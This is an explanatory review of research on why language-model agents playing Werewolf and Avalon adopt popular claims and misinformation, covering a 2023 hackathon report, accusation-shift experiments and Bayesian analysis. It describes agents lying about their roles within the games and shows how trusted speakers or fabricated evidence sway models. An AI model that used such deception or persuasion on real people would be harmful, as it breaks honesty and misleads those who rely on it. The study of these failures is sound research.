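# Why Language Model Agents Adopt Popular Claims and Misinformation in Multi-Agent Games

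## The games and the language models that play them

Hidden-role games, or social deduction games, are party games in which players hold secret roles on opposed teams and use talk and votes to work out who is on which team. A small team whose members know each other has to lie to a larger team, whose members start out knowing almost nothing and have to decide whom to believe. Since 2023, researchers have run these games with language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, as the players.

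The models talk fluently, but researchers have seen them go along with what the other players have just said, or mostly agree on, even when the game has given them better evidence of their own. A 2023 report named this failure. Early explanations were that models rely on the most recent text, that training for user-friendly answers has made them agreeable, and that they reason poorly about other players' claims. To judge between these explanations, readers need to know something about the games, what a model receives on its turn, and what would count as believing too much.

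### The rules

Werewolf is the most studied of these games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-player version that runs on a public platform from Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle. Two players are werewolves, one is the seer, one is the doctor and four are ordinary villagers. The werewolves know each other, but everyone else knows only their own role. Each night the werewolves choose a player to kill, the doctor chooses a player to protect, and the seer chooses a player and learns that player's role. In the morning a moderator announces any death. The survivors then speak in turn, for at most two rounds, and vote on whom to exile. The village wins if it gets rid of both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number.

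The rules vary, and some of the differences affect how much an agent can check. In Game Arena, the moderator reveals the role of anyone who leaves the game, so the village soon learns whether it exiled the right player. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), a paper on training persuasive agents, uses a seven-player version in which the exiled player's role stays secret, so players can keep believing a wrong theory for several in-game days. Players in that version also vote simultaneously, whereas in Game Arena they vote one after another, so later voters can follow earlier ones. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) adds an elected sheriff, who speaks last and whose vote counts as one and a half.

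One Night Ultimate Werewolf shortens the game to one night and one vote. The version in *The Stackelberg Speaker* has five players and seven role cards, two of which lie in the middle of the table. Exactly one player starts as the werewolf. During the night, the seer may look at another player's card or at the two in the middle. The robber may swap cards with another player and look at the new card. The troublemaker may swap two other players' cards without looking at them, and the insomniac checks at the end of the night whether their own card has changed. Everyone then talks and votes, and the village wins if the vote removes the werewolf.

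This variant is awkward because a player's team depends on the card they end up holding, whether or not they know about the swap. The prompt in *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (2024) includes a warning to agents that some players will be wrong about their own role. Evidence can also become outdated. Suppose the seer sees the werewolf card in front of Player 3, and the troublemaker, who acts later, swaps it with Player 5's. The seer's honest report in the morning that Player 3 is the werewolf will be false.

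Avalon is played without eliminating anyone. In the five-player version, Merlin and two loyal servants form the good side, and a minion and an assassin form the evil side. A leader proposes a team for a mission, and all the players vote on it. If a majority approves, the team members secretly choose to pass or fail the mission. All the players then learn how many chose fail, but not who did. One fail is usually enough to make the mission fail. If the majority rejects the team, the next player becomes leader, but the fifth proposal in a row goes ahead regardless of the vote. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three missions succeed, the assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is. Evil wins if the guess is correct, and good wins if it is not. Merlin knows from the start who is evil, and so has a strong reason to hide that knowledge.

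### One agent's turn

An agent here is a language model with a role in the game, which reads the game's history as text and replies with speech, a vote or a move. In Game Arena, for example, the software assembles a prompt whenever an agent has to act. The prompt starts with the rules, the agent's role and an instruction to put the team's victory ahead of the agent's own survival. It then lists who is alive, how past votes went and any private information, such as the seer's results. A chronological log follows, containing every event the agent could observe and its own earlier reasoning. The prompt ends with the current task, such as writing a message to the group or submitting a vote.

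The model's reply contains private reasoning and a public action, either a message or a vote. The software hides the reasoning from the other players and adds the action to the log, with a record of who may see it. The next agent's prompt then includes that message, and the cycle repeats. Players in these text games exchange nothing else, so they can't judge each other by facial expression or tone of voice.

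When a long game produces more text than a model can take in, the Game Arena software cuts the log to its latest 75 per cent, repeatedly if necessary. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, worked with an older model and a much tighter limit. They gave each agent the fifteen most recent messages, some older ones chosen by a set of rules, and a summary the agent had written itself. The system in *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) has the model condense each day's talk into a line or two on what each player claimed. So when an agent ignores good evidence, it may have reasoned badly, or the evidence may no longer have been in its prompt.

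In a sample game that Xu and colleagues print in full, the moderator privately tells the seer, Player 4, "Player 2 is a werewolf!" Player 4 can be certain of this and tells the other players on the second day. For them it is an unproven claim, because a werewolf could have typed the same words about an innocent player. A model receives both the moderator's message and a player's claim as a line of text with a sender's name attached. A human seer would remember having looked, but a model has only the sender's name and the rules about who can be trusted to tell the two apart. Game Arena's prompt may help by listing the seer's results with public facts such as who is alive, separately from the log of events and messages. Xu and colleagues' rules for selecting older messages made the difference less clear, because they gave the same importance score to messages that revealed a role and messages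 that only speculated about one.

Explaining the proposed causes and remedies also requires some technical terms. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then tune it to follow instructions and please users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common tuning method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Sycophancy means agreeing with someone's stated belief to please them, at the expense of accuracy, and RLHF is an obvious possible cause. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Reflection is a step in which an agent privately reviews the history, or its own draft, before it speaks or votes. Xu and colleagues, for instance, had each agent answer seven questions about the game so far and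 then write down its conclusions.

### What counts as believing too much

Agreeing with other players can be sensible, since a villager who believed nobody could do little better than vote at random. A test by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gives some evidence of how much belief can help. To check whether their rules were fair, they had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats for 500 games under each of several sets of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4 per cent of the time. They trace this to a simple plan in which the seer announces their role at once and the doctor protects them every night. The plan works only if the other villagers believe the seer. It worked so well that they restricted the doctor and changed the rules on ties and turn order, which lowered the village's win rate to 56.7 per cent.

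Susceptibility here means shifting belief towards a claim further than the evidence for it warrants. For example, in a seven-player game with two werewolves, a villager with no other information should give Player 2 a one in three chance of being a werewolf, since two of the six other players are. Suppose Player 4 then claims to be the seer and to have identified Player 2 as a werewolf, and that such a claim is three times as likely when Player 2 is a werewolf as when Player 2 is innocent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by three, from 1:2 to 3:2, so the evidence warrants a probability of 60 per cent. A villager who moves to 95 per cent is susceptible, even if Player 2 later turns out to be a werewolf.

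The factor of three is made up, and nobody can determine the true figure from a real game. So researchers mostly use cruder tests, such as whether true accusations influence an agent more than false ones do.

Misinformation here means any false claim made in the game's discussion, whether the speaker is lying or mistaken. An agent that trusts a werewolf posing as the seer has accepted a lie, but it may or may not be susceptible, since a good enough lie will also fool a careful player.

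Honest mistakes can do similar damage. In the sample game from Xu and colleagues, the witch, a village role with one dose of poison, used it on the second night to kill Player 1, a werewolf. The moderator announced the death but not the role. Player 3, an ordinary villager, then told the others that Player 1 had not been a werewolf. Later that day the seer correctly named Player 2 as a werewolf, but added that at least two werewolves remained, when there was only one. By the third day all five survivors on the village side were talking about a second werewolf who did not exist. Two of them voted for Player 7, a villager, and the only vote against Player 2 came from Player 7. It is hard to tell from the transcript whether the later speakers copied Player 3 or made the same mistake independently. The model was also a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, far weaker than current ones. Even so,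 a study that counts only lies would miss mistakes like these.

An agent may also follow the prevailing opinion against its own evidence. The prevailing opinion is the view expressed by most players who have spoken so far, which early in a round may be the view of one player. For example, a seer might check Player 5, learn that Player 5 is a villager, and still vote to exile Player 5 because everyone else is doing so. Most private evidence is weaker than a seer's check, though, and an agent with only a vague suspicion might be right to defer to five others who disagree, depending on whether the five decided independently. If each followed the one before, which is called an information cascade, their five votes may carry little more evidence than the first vote alone.

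### Why researchers use these games

Persuasion and misinformation are hard to study where they normally occur. Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, a thesis on the hidden-role game Secret Hitler, notes that online discussion has many variables that experimenters don't control, while a game has fixed rules and can be repeated. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, add that hidden roles give agents an open incentive to deceive and closed rules make each deceptive act "observable and scorable".

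These games appeal to researchers mainly because the software assigns the roles, so there is a record of the right answer. A researcher can stop the game, ask an agent who the werewolves are, and check the reply. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, train agents by comparing their guesses with the true roles at the point where they make them. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, have a model rate players from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf) just before an accusation, and then report how far the accusation shifted each rating. In this literature, "belief" means an answer of this kind, with no implication about what, if anything, the model experiences.

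Wins and losses are much less informative. Zhang and colleagues point out that a result depends on a long chain of inference, talk, luck and other players' errors, and that a player can easily make a sensible move in a losing game.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of susceptibility. Across 31,472 games of Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that every model scored close to the maximum for voting success, while precision in identifying opponents was around 0.65 for all of them. They attribute this to capable models settling on a shared target during the discussion to avoid standing out or revealing what they know. An agent may have privately identified a werewolf and still vote for someone else to keep its cover. A vote with the majority can therefore reflect either susceptibility or competent play, and telling them apart requires asking the agent what it believed before it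 voted.

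## The 2023 report that named the failure

In October 2023, Wang, Deng and three colleagues entered a hackathon with *Exploring Failures*, a short paper on how language models go wrong in hidden-role games. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, play three games and collected examples of bad play. They sorted the examples into six kinds of failure and listed "Susceptibility to prevailing opinion and misinformation" first.

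The AI safety organisation Apart Research ran the hackathon, and local groups hosted some of the sites. Lausanne AI Alignment's notice for one site, *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL*, invited people to spend 48 hours searching for the most concerning failures of systems with several AIs. Suitable demonstrations could go into a larger report with the Cooperative AI Foundation. Wang and colleagues, like the other entrants, were therefore looking for failures, and they mostly print single examples and give only one success rate.

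The 2023 report covers agents playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, Avalon and Chameleon, a quick word game. In Chameleon, all the players learn a topic, such as countries, and everyone except the chameleon also learns a secret word. Each player gives a clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. Across the three games, agents broke rules, got facts wrong, gave away too much, changed their lies between rounds and cast votes that contradicted their own stated reasons. GPT-3.5 made more errors than GPT-4, but the report doesn't break this down by type of failure.

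Wang and colleagues' diagnoses need some caution. In one game of Chameleon, the secret word was Brazil. Player 1's clue was that the country is in South America, and Player 2, who also knew the word, then voted for Player 1 as the chameleon. Wang and colleagues attribute this to inadequate knowledge, reasoning that Player 2 didn't believe the clue. But Player 2's own clue was that the country has the largest population in South America, so it knew Brazil was there and must have voted for Player 1 for some other reason.

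### The seer's hand

To test susceptibility, the authors themselves wrote a 19-message history of a five-player game of One Night Ultimate Werewolf and asked a model to cast Player 1's vote. The game had one villager, one seer, one robber, one troublemaker and one werewolf.

During the night, Player 1, the seer, looked at Player 2's card and saw the werewolf. Player 5, the robber, chose not to swap with anyone. Player 3, the troublemaker, then swapped the cards of Players 2 and 4. In the morning, each player spoke once.

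| Player | Card at the start | Claim in the morning | Card at the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seer | Checked Player 2, who is the werewolf | Seer |
| 2 | Werewolf | Is a villager and did nothing at night | Villager |
| 3 | Troublemaker | Swapped Players 2 and 4 | Troublemaker |
| 4 | Villager | Began as a villager, but has a new role if Player 3 is right | Werewolf |
| 5 | Robber | Did not swap with anyone | Robber |

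To vote well, Player 1 has to work out who now holds the werewolf card. Wang and colleagues conclude that Player 4 has it, because Player 3 claims to have moved it there and nobody else claims to be the troublemaker.

Player 1 also has a better reason to believe Player 3. Player 1 saw the only werewolf card in front of Player 2, so Players 3, 4 and 5 must have started on the village side. They will still want to catch the werewolf unless one of them has learned of a change of team, and only the robber, who sees the new card after a swap, could have learned that. So Player 3 would have a motive to lie only as a robber who had taken Player 2's card. Then Player 5's claim to be the robber would also be false, and Player 5 would have had no reason to make it. It is much simpler to suppose that Players 3, 4 and 5 are telling the truth about their starting roles.

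The answer is still uncertain, because Player 5 might be a robber who is lying about the swap. The robber acts before the troublemaker. If Player 5 had already taken the werewolf card, Player 3's swap gave Player 4 only the robber card, and the village should vote for Player 5.

How much this matters depends on how robbers play. Suppose a robber swaps half the time, picks one of the other four players at random, and always denies the swap after picking up the werewolf card but otherwise admits it. Then the probability is 1/2 for no swap and 1/8 for a swap with Player 2, so Player 4 is four times as likely as Player 5 to be the werewolf. If robbers swap four times in five, both probabilities are 1/5 and the odds are even. Player 4 is a sensible vote unless robbers nearly always swap, and Player 2 is a bad vote in either case.

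Such a robber appears in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, a later paper co-written by three of the same authors. In its "hard" test setting, the robber takes the werewolf card from a player the seer has just checked. In a game printed in the paper with those roles, the robber opens the discussion by claiming to be the seer. The real seer still calls the original werewolf a werewolf in the last round of discussion, but then correctly votes for the robber.

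In the 2023 test, the model's success rate was "only close to 20%", while a random vote among the four other players would be right 25 per cent of the time. The gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that something was actively misleading the model. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of runs, but random voting would produce four or fewer correct votes in 20 runs about 41 per cent of the time, and 20 or fewer in 100 runs about 15 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also don't specify which of the two models they used or how the wrong votes were distributed. The distribution would have been more informative than the success rate.

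### Believing too much, or losing track of a card

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gave too much weight to what Players 2 and 4 said in the morning and too little to what the seer had seen at night. They describe the model as susceptible "even when presented with direct, concrete evidence to the contrary".

This reading doesn't fit the report's own example game. The seer's evidence was out of date by morning, and the seer had to believe another player to find that out. A seer who trusted nobody would have voted for Player 2 and lost.

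It is also hard to find a prevailing opinion that could have misled the model. Player 1, the model's own character, accused Player 2, and Player 5 repeated the accusation. No one accused any other player. The only clear misinformation was Player 2's false claim to have been a villager all along. Player 2 did hold the villager card by then, so believing the claim would have steered Player 1 away from a wrong vote.

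If most of the wrong votes went to Player 2, the model probably stuck to the seer's check instead of updating it, which is close to the opposite of susceptibility. Votes for Players 3 or 5 would need another explanation.

The only answer printed in the report is odd in a different way. The model correctly recalled that Player 2 had been the werewolf and that Player 3 claimed to have swapped Players 2 and 4. It then noted that Players 2 and 4 both claimed to be the villager, and concluded that Player 2 was "most likely the Robber". Nobody in the game had suggested this. Player 5 had claimed to be the robber, and a swap between Players 2 and 4 would not have moved Player 5's card. The model was also asked to name the werewolf, but it didn't. It seems to have had the relevant facts but been unable to combine them.

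Models were only beginning to manage this kind of task in 2023. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) cites an earlier test in which models had to track objects moving between boxes. Text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size, failed completely, and GPT-3.5 was the first to show the ability. The paper's own test uses short stories. People asked to say in their own words where an object ended up were right 75.3 per cent of the time, while two models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes. A failure to follow one swap in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

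*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how such failures happen. The researchers examined the internal activity of models as they read about objects going in and out of boxes. Once the question became clear, the models gathered the relevant mentions from the earlier text instead of keeping a running record of where everything was. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked in a similar way, the hand would probably mislead them, because several messages connect Player 2 with the word "werewolf" and none connects Player 4 with it. This is a guess, because Tang and colleagues studied other models and a game without liars.

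The swap is also hard to follow because "Players 2 and 4" identifies the people, not the cards, so a reader must remember who held what. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 models on puzzles with the same difficulty, in which four letters sit in four boxes and the boxes' contents are swapped. When the models wrote out the full arrangement after every swap, the best one, with 14 billion parameters, was right more than 99 per cent of the time even after 24 swaps. When it had to answer immediately, it solved 58 per cent of the puzzles with two swaps and did no better than guessing on those with four or more.

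Wang and colleagues asked for a vote and "a concise reason". The printed answer contains a few lines of reasoning but doesn't list who held which card after the swap. Asking for more detailed reasoning might have helped. But the hand has only one swap, so brevity is unlikely to fully explain the failure.

The rules may also have caused trouble. The prompt doesn't state that a player who loses the werewolf card stops being the werewolf, so the agent has to infer it. A model that missed this could track the swap correctly and still vote for Player 2.

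Two small changes to the hand would have separated these possibilities. In one version, the moderator could announce the swap to everyone. If the model still failed, distrust of Player 3 could not be the reason. In another, nobody would swap cards, and the other players would all accuse an innocent Player 4. A seer who then abandoned Player 2 would show the weakness the authors had in mind.

### Seven players endorse a team

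The other evidence for susceptibility comes from a discussion in a game of Avalon. The authors' seven-player version has four good players (Merlin, Percival and two loyal servants) and three evil ones (Morgana, the assassin and the minion). Percival gets a clue to Merlin's identity, and Morgana tries to mislead Percival by posing as Merlin.

In the transcript, the proposed team for a two-player mission is Players 1 and 4, and all seven players speak in support of it. Player 2, claiming to be a loyal servant, says it trusts both members' intentions. Player 3, claiming to be Percival, sees "no reason to doubt" them at this stage. The rest sound much the same. Wang and colleagues comment that the model tends to go along with the others and rarely challenges anyone.

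The agents sound agreeable, though it isn't obvious what they should have objected to. In another excerpt, apparently from the same game, Player 3 makes the remark in the opening round, before any mission. At that point a loyal servant has no evidence against Players 1 and 4 in particular, and if the group rejected the team, the next leader wouldn't have any either.

A servant has reason to be suspicious of the other players in general. Three of the six are evil, so two picked at random will both be good only one time in five. A servant could reasonably hold out for a two-player team that includes them, since the other member would be good half the time. A servant who expresses trust in both Players 1 and 4 goes beyond the evidence, though approving the team to learn something from the mission may still be good play.

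The wording of the prompt may have made approval look safer than it was. According to the prompt, the first mission fails if there is "more than one opposing vote". The authors probably meant one or more, which is the usual rule. Under the literal wording, though, a two-player mission fails only if both members are evil. A servant judging a random pair would face a one-in-five chance of that, so an agent that read the rule this way had good reason to approve.

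The players who do have information have other reasons to agree. Merlin has to avoid objecting too accurately, and the evil players want to pass as good. For example, Wang and colleagues also quote Player 3's remark under a different failure, inconsistent deception. Player 3 claimed to be Percival in one round and a loyal servant in the next, and they treat this as a lie that the agent failed to keep up. If Player 3 was lying about being Percival, the friendly endorsement was part of the disguise and can't also count as evidence that the agent was following the group.

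A later discussion is a better test because the players have a record to argue from. Four of the five authors also worked on a follow-up two months later. *Cooperation on the Fly* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) prints a fifth-round discussion among GPT-4 agents in which all seven again approve the team, this time Players 2, 3, 6 and 7. Player 2 points out that the same four completed the previous mission together. Player 5 then says, falsely, that Player 6 hasn't been on a mission recently, and nobody corrects this. Player 7, who was on the previous mission with Player 6, even describes Player 6 as an unknown quantity.

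Yet the good players were right to approve the team. In this version, evil team members must vote for failure, and a mission in the fourth or fifth round fails only if it gets two such votes. The four players who succeeded in the fourth round were therefore certain to succeed again in the fifth. At least two evil players were off the team and had reason to want it rejected, but they also approved it, perhaps to avoid suspicion. The group left a false claim unchallenged but still reached a conclusion that the evidence supported.

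### The suspected causes and the proposed remedy

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues suggest three possible reasons the models are susceptible: recent information sways them, they are designed to prioritize user-friendly output, and they lack the critical reasoning expected of people. Wang and colleagues did not test these explanations, but other researchers have since investigated all three.

The report's examples offer little support for the idea that the model favors recent information. In the seer's hand, the news about the swap came after the seer's check, so a preference for newer information should have pushed the model towards the right answer. The printed reply also starts with the check, so the model had evidently not forgotten it.

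Shi and colleagues make a more direct case for recency. They observed that players tended to concentrate on the last round and neglect earlier ones. They then gave team leaders a record of past events and had them write a short program to deduce who was good. The share of chosen teams that were capable of succeeding rose from 64 to 83 per cent, with 30 games in each condition. But this changed both the leaders' memory and their method of reasoning, so it doesn't show how much neglecting earlier rounds had worsened their choices.

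Wang and colleagues also consider giving agents that change their lies a fuller memory of previous rounds, but warn that too much history could make susceptibility worse. This warning is in tension with the idea that agents rely too heavily on recent text. If agents neglect older messages, showing them those messages again should help, but if the problem is the amount of text, it should hurt. Wang and colleagues suggest retrieving old messages selectively, by criteria such as importance and consistency. The seer's hand can't show which explanation is right, since 19 messages is not a long history.

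The idea about user-friendly output seems plausible from the Avalon transcript, where the players thank and reassure each other. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both been tuned to be helpful assistants. Without a base model or a differently tuned one for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the tuning made the players agree with each other or only made them polite.

Weak critical reasoning is the hardest of the suggested explanations to test, because it nearly restates the failure. GPT-4's lower error rate would be consistent with it, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

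As a remedy, Wang and colleagues recommend building "critical thinking and reflection mechanisms" into the models. They don't specify what an agent should reflect on, which matters in the seer's hand. An instruction to be more sceptical of other players could have led Player 1 to dismiss Player 3's claim and vote confidently for Player 2. An instruction to write down who held each card after every claimed move would have had a better chance of leading Player 1 to Player 4.

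## How an accusation changes a listening agent's beliefs

Wang and colleagues recorded only the seer's final vote, so they couldn't tell which message, if any, had misled the model. Yang and colleagues looked at single messages instead. They took accusations from finished games of Werewolf and asked models what they thought of the accuser and the accused before and after reading each accusation.

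### Measuring a shift

The researchers first had agents play 200 seven-player games, each with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. The agents ran on seven open-weight models, and their prompts gave no strategy advice. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 messages in the daytime talk in which a player cast doubt on someone. It sorted them into soft suspicions, which only raise the possibility that a player is a werewolf, and direct accusations, which state it as fact. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of the messages and agreed with Claude on 144.

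For each accusation, the researchers picked one or two surviving village-side players at random. For each player, they gave the model under test everything that player had seen, and the model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (village) to +3 (werewolf). The model then received the same history again, together with the accusation and its own two ratings, and reported how far the accusation had shifted its belief about the accuser and the target. Shifts also run from −3 to +3, and a positive shift means more suspicion.

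The 2025 AIWolf contest for Werewolf-playing programs provides an example from another set of games. *Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions* (Watanabe and Kano, 2025) prints part of a five-player game in which an agent called Shion claimed to be the seer and to have found that Servas was a werewolf. Shion was actually the "possessed", a human role that sides with the werewolves and has no powers, so it had not checked anyone. Suppose a model reads this game as Benjamin, a villager, and starts with ratings of −1 for Shion and 0 for Servas. After Shion's message, it might report a shift of +2 for Servas and −1 for Shion. It would then strongly suspect Servas and trust Shion a little more than before.

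Those ratings are invented, but the log contains Benjamin's actual reply. Another player, Shizue, had also claimed to be the seer and had declared Benjamin human. The game has only one seer, so anyone who believes Shizue has to reject Shion's result. Benjamin cited Shizue's verdict but still accepted Shion's accusation and announced a vote against Servas, whom the players then eliminated.

### What the listeners did

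Yang and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models, from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. They ran 11 of them both with and without a chain of thought, for a total of 40 configurations.

A direct accusation from a village-side player raised suspicion of the target by 0.98 on average, and one from a werewolf raised it by 0.74. Soft suspicions raised it about half as much, by 0.49 and 0.30. Accusers usually gained trust as well. After a direct accusation, suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.51 for village-side players and by 0.34 for werewolves. In models of 30 billion parameters and above, the werewolf's gain in trust shrank to 0.08, but suspicion of the target still rose by 0.66.

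The researchers then grouped the results by how the model had rated the accuser beforehand. They counted ratings of −3 and −2 as trust, +2 and +3 as distrust, and anything in between as neutral. The table gives the average shift in suspicion of the target.

| Accuser | Up to 4 billion parameters | 30 billion and above | All 40 configurations | Six closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted villager | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
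| Trusted werewolf | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Neutral villager | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Neutral werewolf | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Distrusted villager | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.46 |
| Distrusted werewolf | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.14 | −0.62 |

"Villager" here means everyone on the village side. These averages seem to mix soft suspicions with direct accusations, because direct accusations by village-side players produced an average shift of 0.94 in the smallest models, but all three village rows for those models are below 0.8. The rows are therefore better compared with each other than with the earlier figures.

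The last column comes from a preliminary experiment in an appendix on six closed models: Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, two versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper's limitations section, however, says that the evaluation leaves out closed models. These six were much harder to fool. After a werewolf directly accused a player, the models' suspicion of that player fell by 0.13 and their suspicion of the werewolf rose by 0.50. But they still followed accusers they trusted, including werewolves.

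### How far an accusation should move a listener

A positive shift can be reasonable, because accusations carry some information. Yang and colleagues don't state how often the accusations were true, but this can be estimated from the average shifts they report for true, false and all accusations. For neutral village-side accusers, these averages are 0.82, 0.51 and 0.71, which implies that about 65 per cent of the accusations were true. The same calculation gives about 11 per cent for werewolves, because a werewolf's only true target is its partner. Both percentages are rough because the averages are rounded.

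Consider a villager at the start of a seven-player game who knows only these rates. Two of the six other players are werewolves.

- If the accuser is certainly on the village side, there are two werewolves among the other five players. The target's chance of being one is 40 per cent before the accusation and 65 per cent after it.
- If the accuser is certainly a werewolf, only one is left among the other five. The chance is 20 per cent before and 11 per cent after.
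- If the villager has no idea, and both sides accuse equally readily, the chance goes from 33 per cent to 47 per cent (two thirds of 65 plus one third of 11).

So a listener who ignored an unknown accuser would be discarding evidence. An accusation is probably weaker evidence than this, though, because villagers tend to accuse players who already look guilty from votes and talk the listener has also seen.

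On these rates, an accusation should count in the target's favour only if the listener is at least about 74 per cent sure that the accuser is a werewolf. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses two mathematical models of how people should treat unreliable speakers. In one, the worst possible speaker is no better than a coin flip, so a listener learns nothing from them. In the other, the listener should take what an "anti-reliable" speaker says as evidence for the opposite, and a known werewolf is close to being such a speaker.

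By this standard, the six closed models reacted sensibly to werewolves they distrusted, and the open models with at least 30 billion parameters barely did, with a shift of −0.12. The smallest models moved in the wrong direction, unless their ratings of +2 and +3 expressed much less than 74 per cent confidence. That is hard to rule out because the scale has no probabilities attached.

### The accuser or the accusation

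Yang and colleagues focus mainly on accusations from players the models trusted. Accusations from trusted village-side players shifted the models' beliefs by 0.94, and those from trusted werewolves shifted them by 0.96. The researchers conclude that models tend to accept a trusted player's accusation without considering that the player may be mistaken or lying.

The match between the two figures doesn't establish this, because a perfectly consistent listener would also show equal shifts. A listener can't see which team the accuser is on, so if it has given a villager and a werewolf the same rating, it has no reason to treat their accusations differently, apart from what they say. The error may have come earlier, when the model rated a werewolf −2 or −3.

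The published averages don't show whether a shift of 0.95 is too large, because they don't give the share of trusted accusers who were werewolves. The models' trust seems to have been only loosely related to who was actually a werewolf. Before the accusations, models of up to 4 billion parameters rated real werewolves just 0.80 points above real villagers on the seven-level scale. The gap was about 1.3 in models above 10 billion parameters and 2.01 in the six closed models. More accurate trust could explain much of the closed models' better performance.

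A more serious failing is that when the models trusted the accuser, false accusations moved them slightly more than true ones (0.96 against 0.94 for village-side accusers, and 0.97 against 0.89 for werewolves). When they were neutral toward a village-side accuser, true accusations had clearly more effect (0.82 against 0.51). The models could evidently pick up some signs that an accusation was weak, but those signs made no difference once they trusted the speaker. Real werewolves tended to have higher ratings to begin with, which left less room for a true accusation to raise them, but this should have affected the neutral group too.

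Outside games, too, a model can be swayed by evidence it is able to recognize as false. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a test in which four sources disagree and one backs its claim with an impossibly precise statistic. Claude Opus 4.5 shifted its estimate as much for the fabricated statistic as for a valid one, yet it spotted every fabrication when asked about the statistics in isolation.

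To find out where misplaced trust comes from, researchers would need ratings from earlier in the game. Mirakhor (2026) collects something similar in AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the hidden-role game Among Us, by asking agents for their beliefs at fixed points during meetings. Such data could show which earlier remark made a werewolf look innocent.

### Credit for accusing

The trust that accusers gain is harder to justify than the suspicion that falls on their targets. *Building trust by tearing others down* (Kennedy and Schweitzer, 2018) found in five studies that people also trusted someone more for accusing another person of unethical behaviour, provided that they suspected no ulterior motive and thought the accuser was defending moral norms. In Werewolf, everyone should suspect an ulterior motive, because werewolves win by getting villagers exiled. An accusation is evidence of the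 accuser's innocence only if villagers make accusations more readily than werewolves do, or make different ones.

How much a listener should trust an accuser also depends on whom they accuse. In both models that Collins and colleagues discuss, a listener should trust a speaker more after a claim that already seemed likely, and less after a surprising one. An agent that already suspects Player 2 therefore has some reason to think better of a player who accuses Player 2, while an agent that thought Player 2 innocent should think worse of the accuser. Yang and colleagues' averages don't separate these cases, so some of the credit accusers received may have been deserved.

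When a model of up to 4 billion parameters distrusted a werewolf, and the werewolf then accused someone, the model's suspicion of the werewolf fell by 0.56. In models of 30 billion parameters and above, it rose by 0.47. A suspected werewolf may therefore gain a small model's trust by accusing someone, and if that trust lasts, the model will give more weight to the werewolf's next accusation.

### Models that can see their earlier ratings

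Yang and colleagues showed each model its first ratings when they asked for the shift, so that it would focus on the new message. They acknowledge that this may have anchored the models, making them stick too closely to their first ratings.

Experiments on factual questions suggest that the effect could be large. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then passed on advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent, and let the first model change its answer. They showed the model its original answer in some runs and hid it in others. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when the original was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden.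 When the advice contradicted its original answer, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent.

If the same happens in Werewolf, models that couldn't see their earlier ratings would follow accusers even more than Yang and colleagues report. The comparisons between groups are probably more reliable than the sizes of the shifts. In the latitude test, more accurate advice changed more answers whether or not the model could see its original answer, and the effect of accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. But judging a player's loyalty is very different from estimating a city's latitude, so only rerunning the Werewolf test with the ratings hidden would show whether the same holds there.

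Kumaran and colleagues also compared the models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which helps to explain why even distrusted accusers have some influence. When its initial answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to contradictory advice about 2.6 times as strongly as the ideal reasoner would, but its response to supporting advice was almost exactly right. Advice with a stated accuracy of 50 per cent is worthless on a question with two options, yet Gemma usually changed its answer when such advice contradicted it, unless its initial confidence had been above about 77 per cent. Contradiction seems to have an effect of its own, regardless of what the model is told about the source.

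### Positive and negative statements

An accusation also has a tone, and Watanabe and Kano tested whether tone alone can sway a decision in a study at the 2025 AIWolfDial workshop. Thirteen GPT-4o agents discussed two training plans for new employees, Plan 000 and Plan 111, without any information about either. Four agents argued for one plan in a positive style that appealed to trust and empathy, and four argued for the other in a negative style meant to cause anxiety or suspicion. The remaining five stayed neutral during the discussion and then voted.

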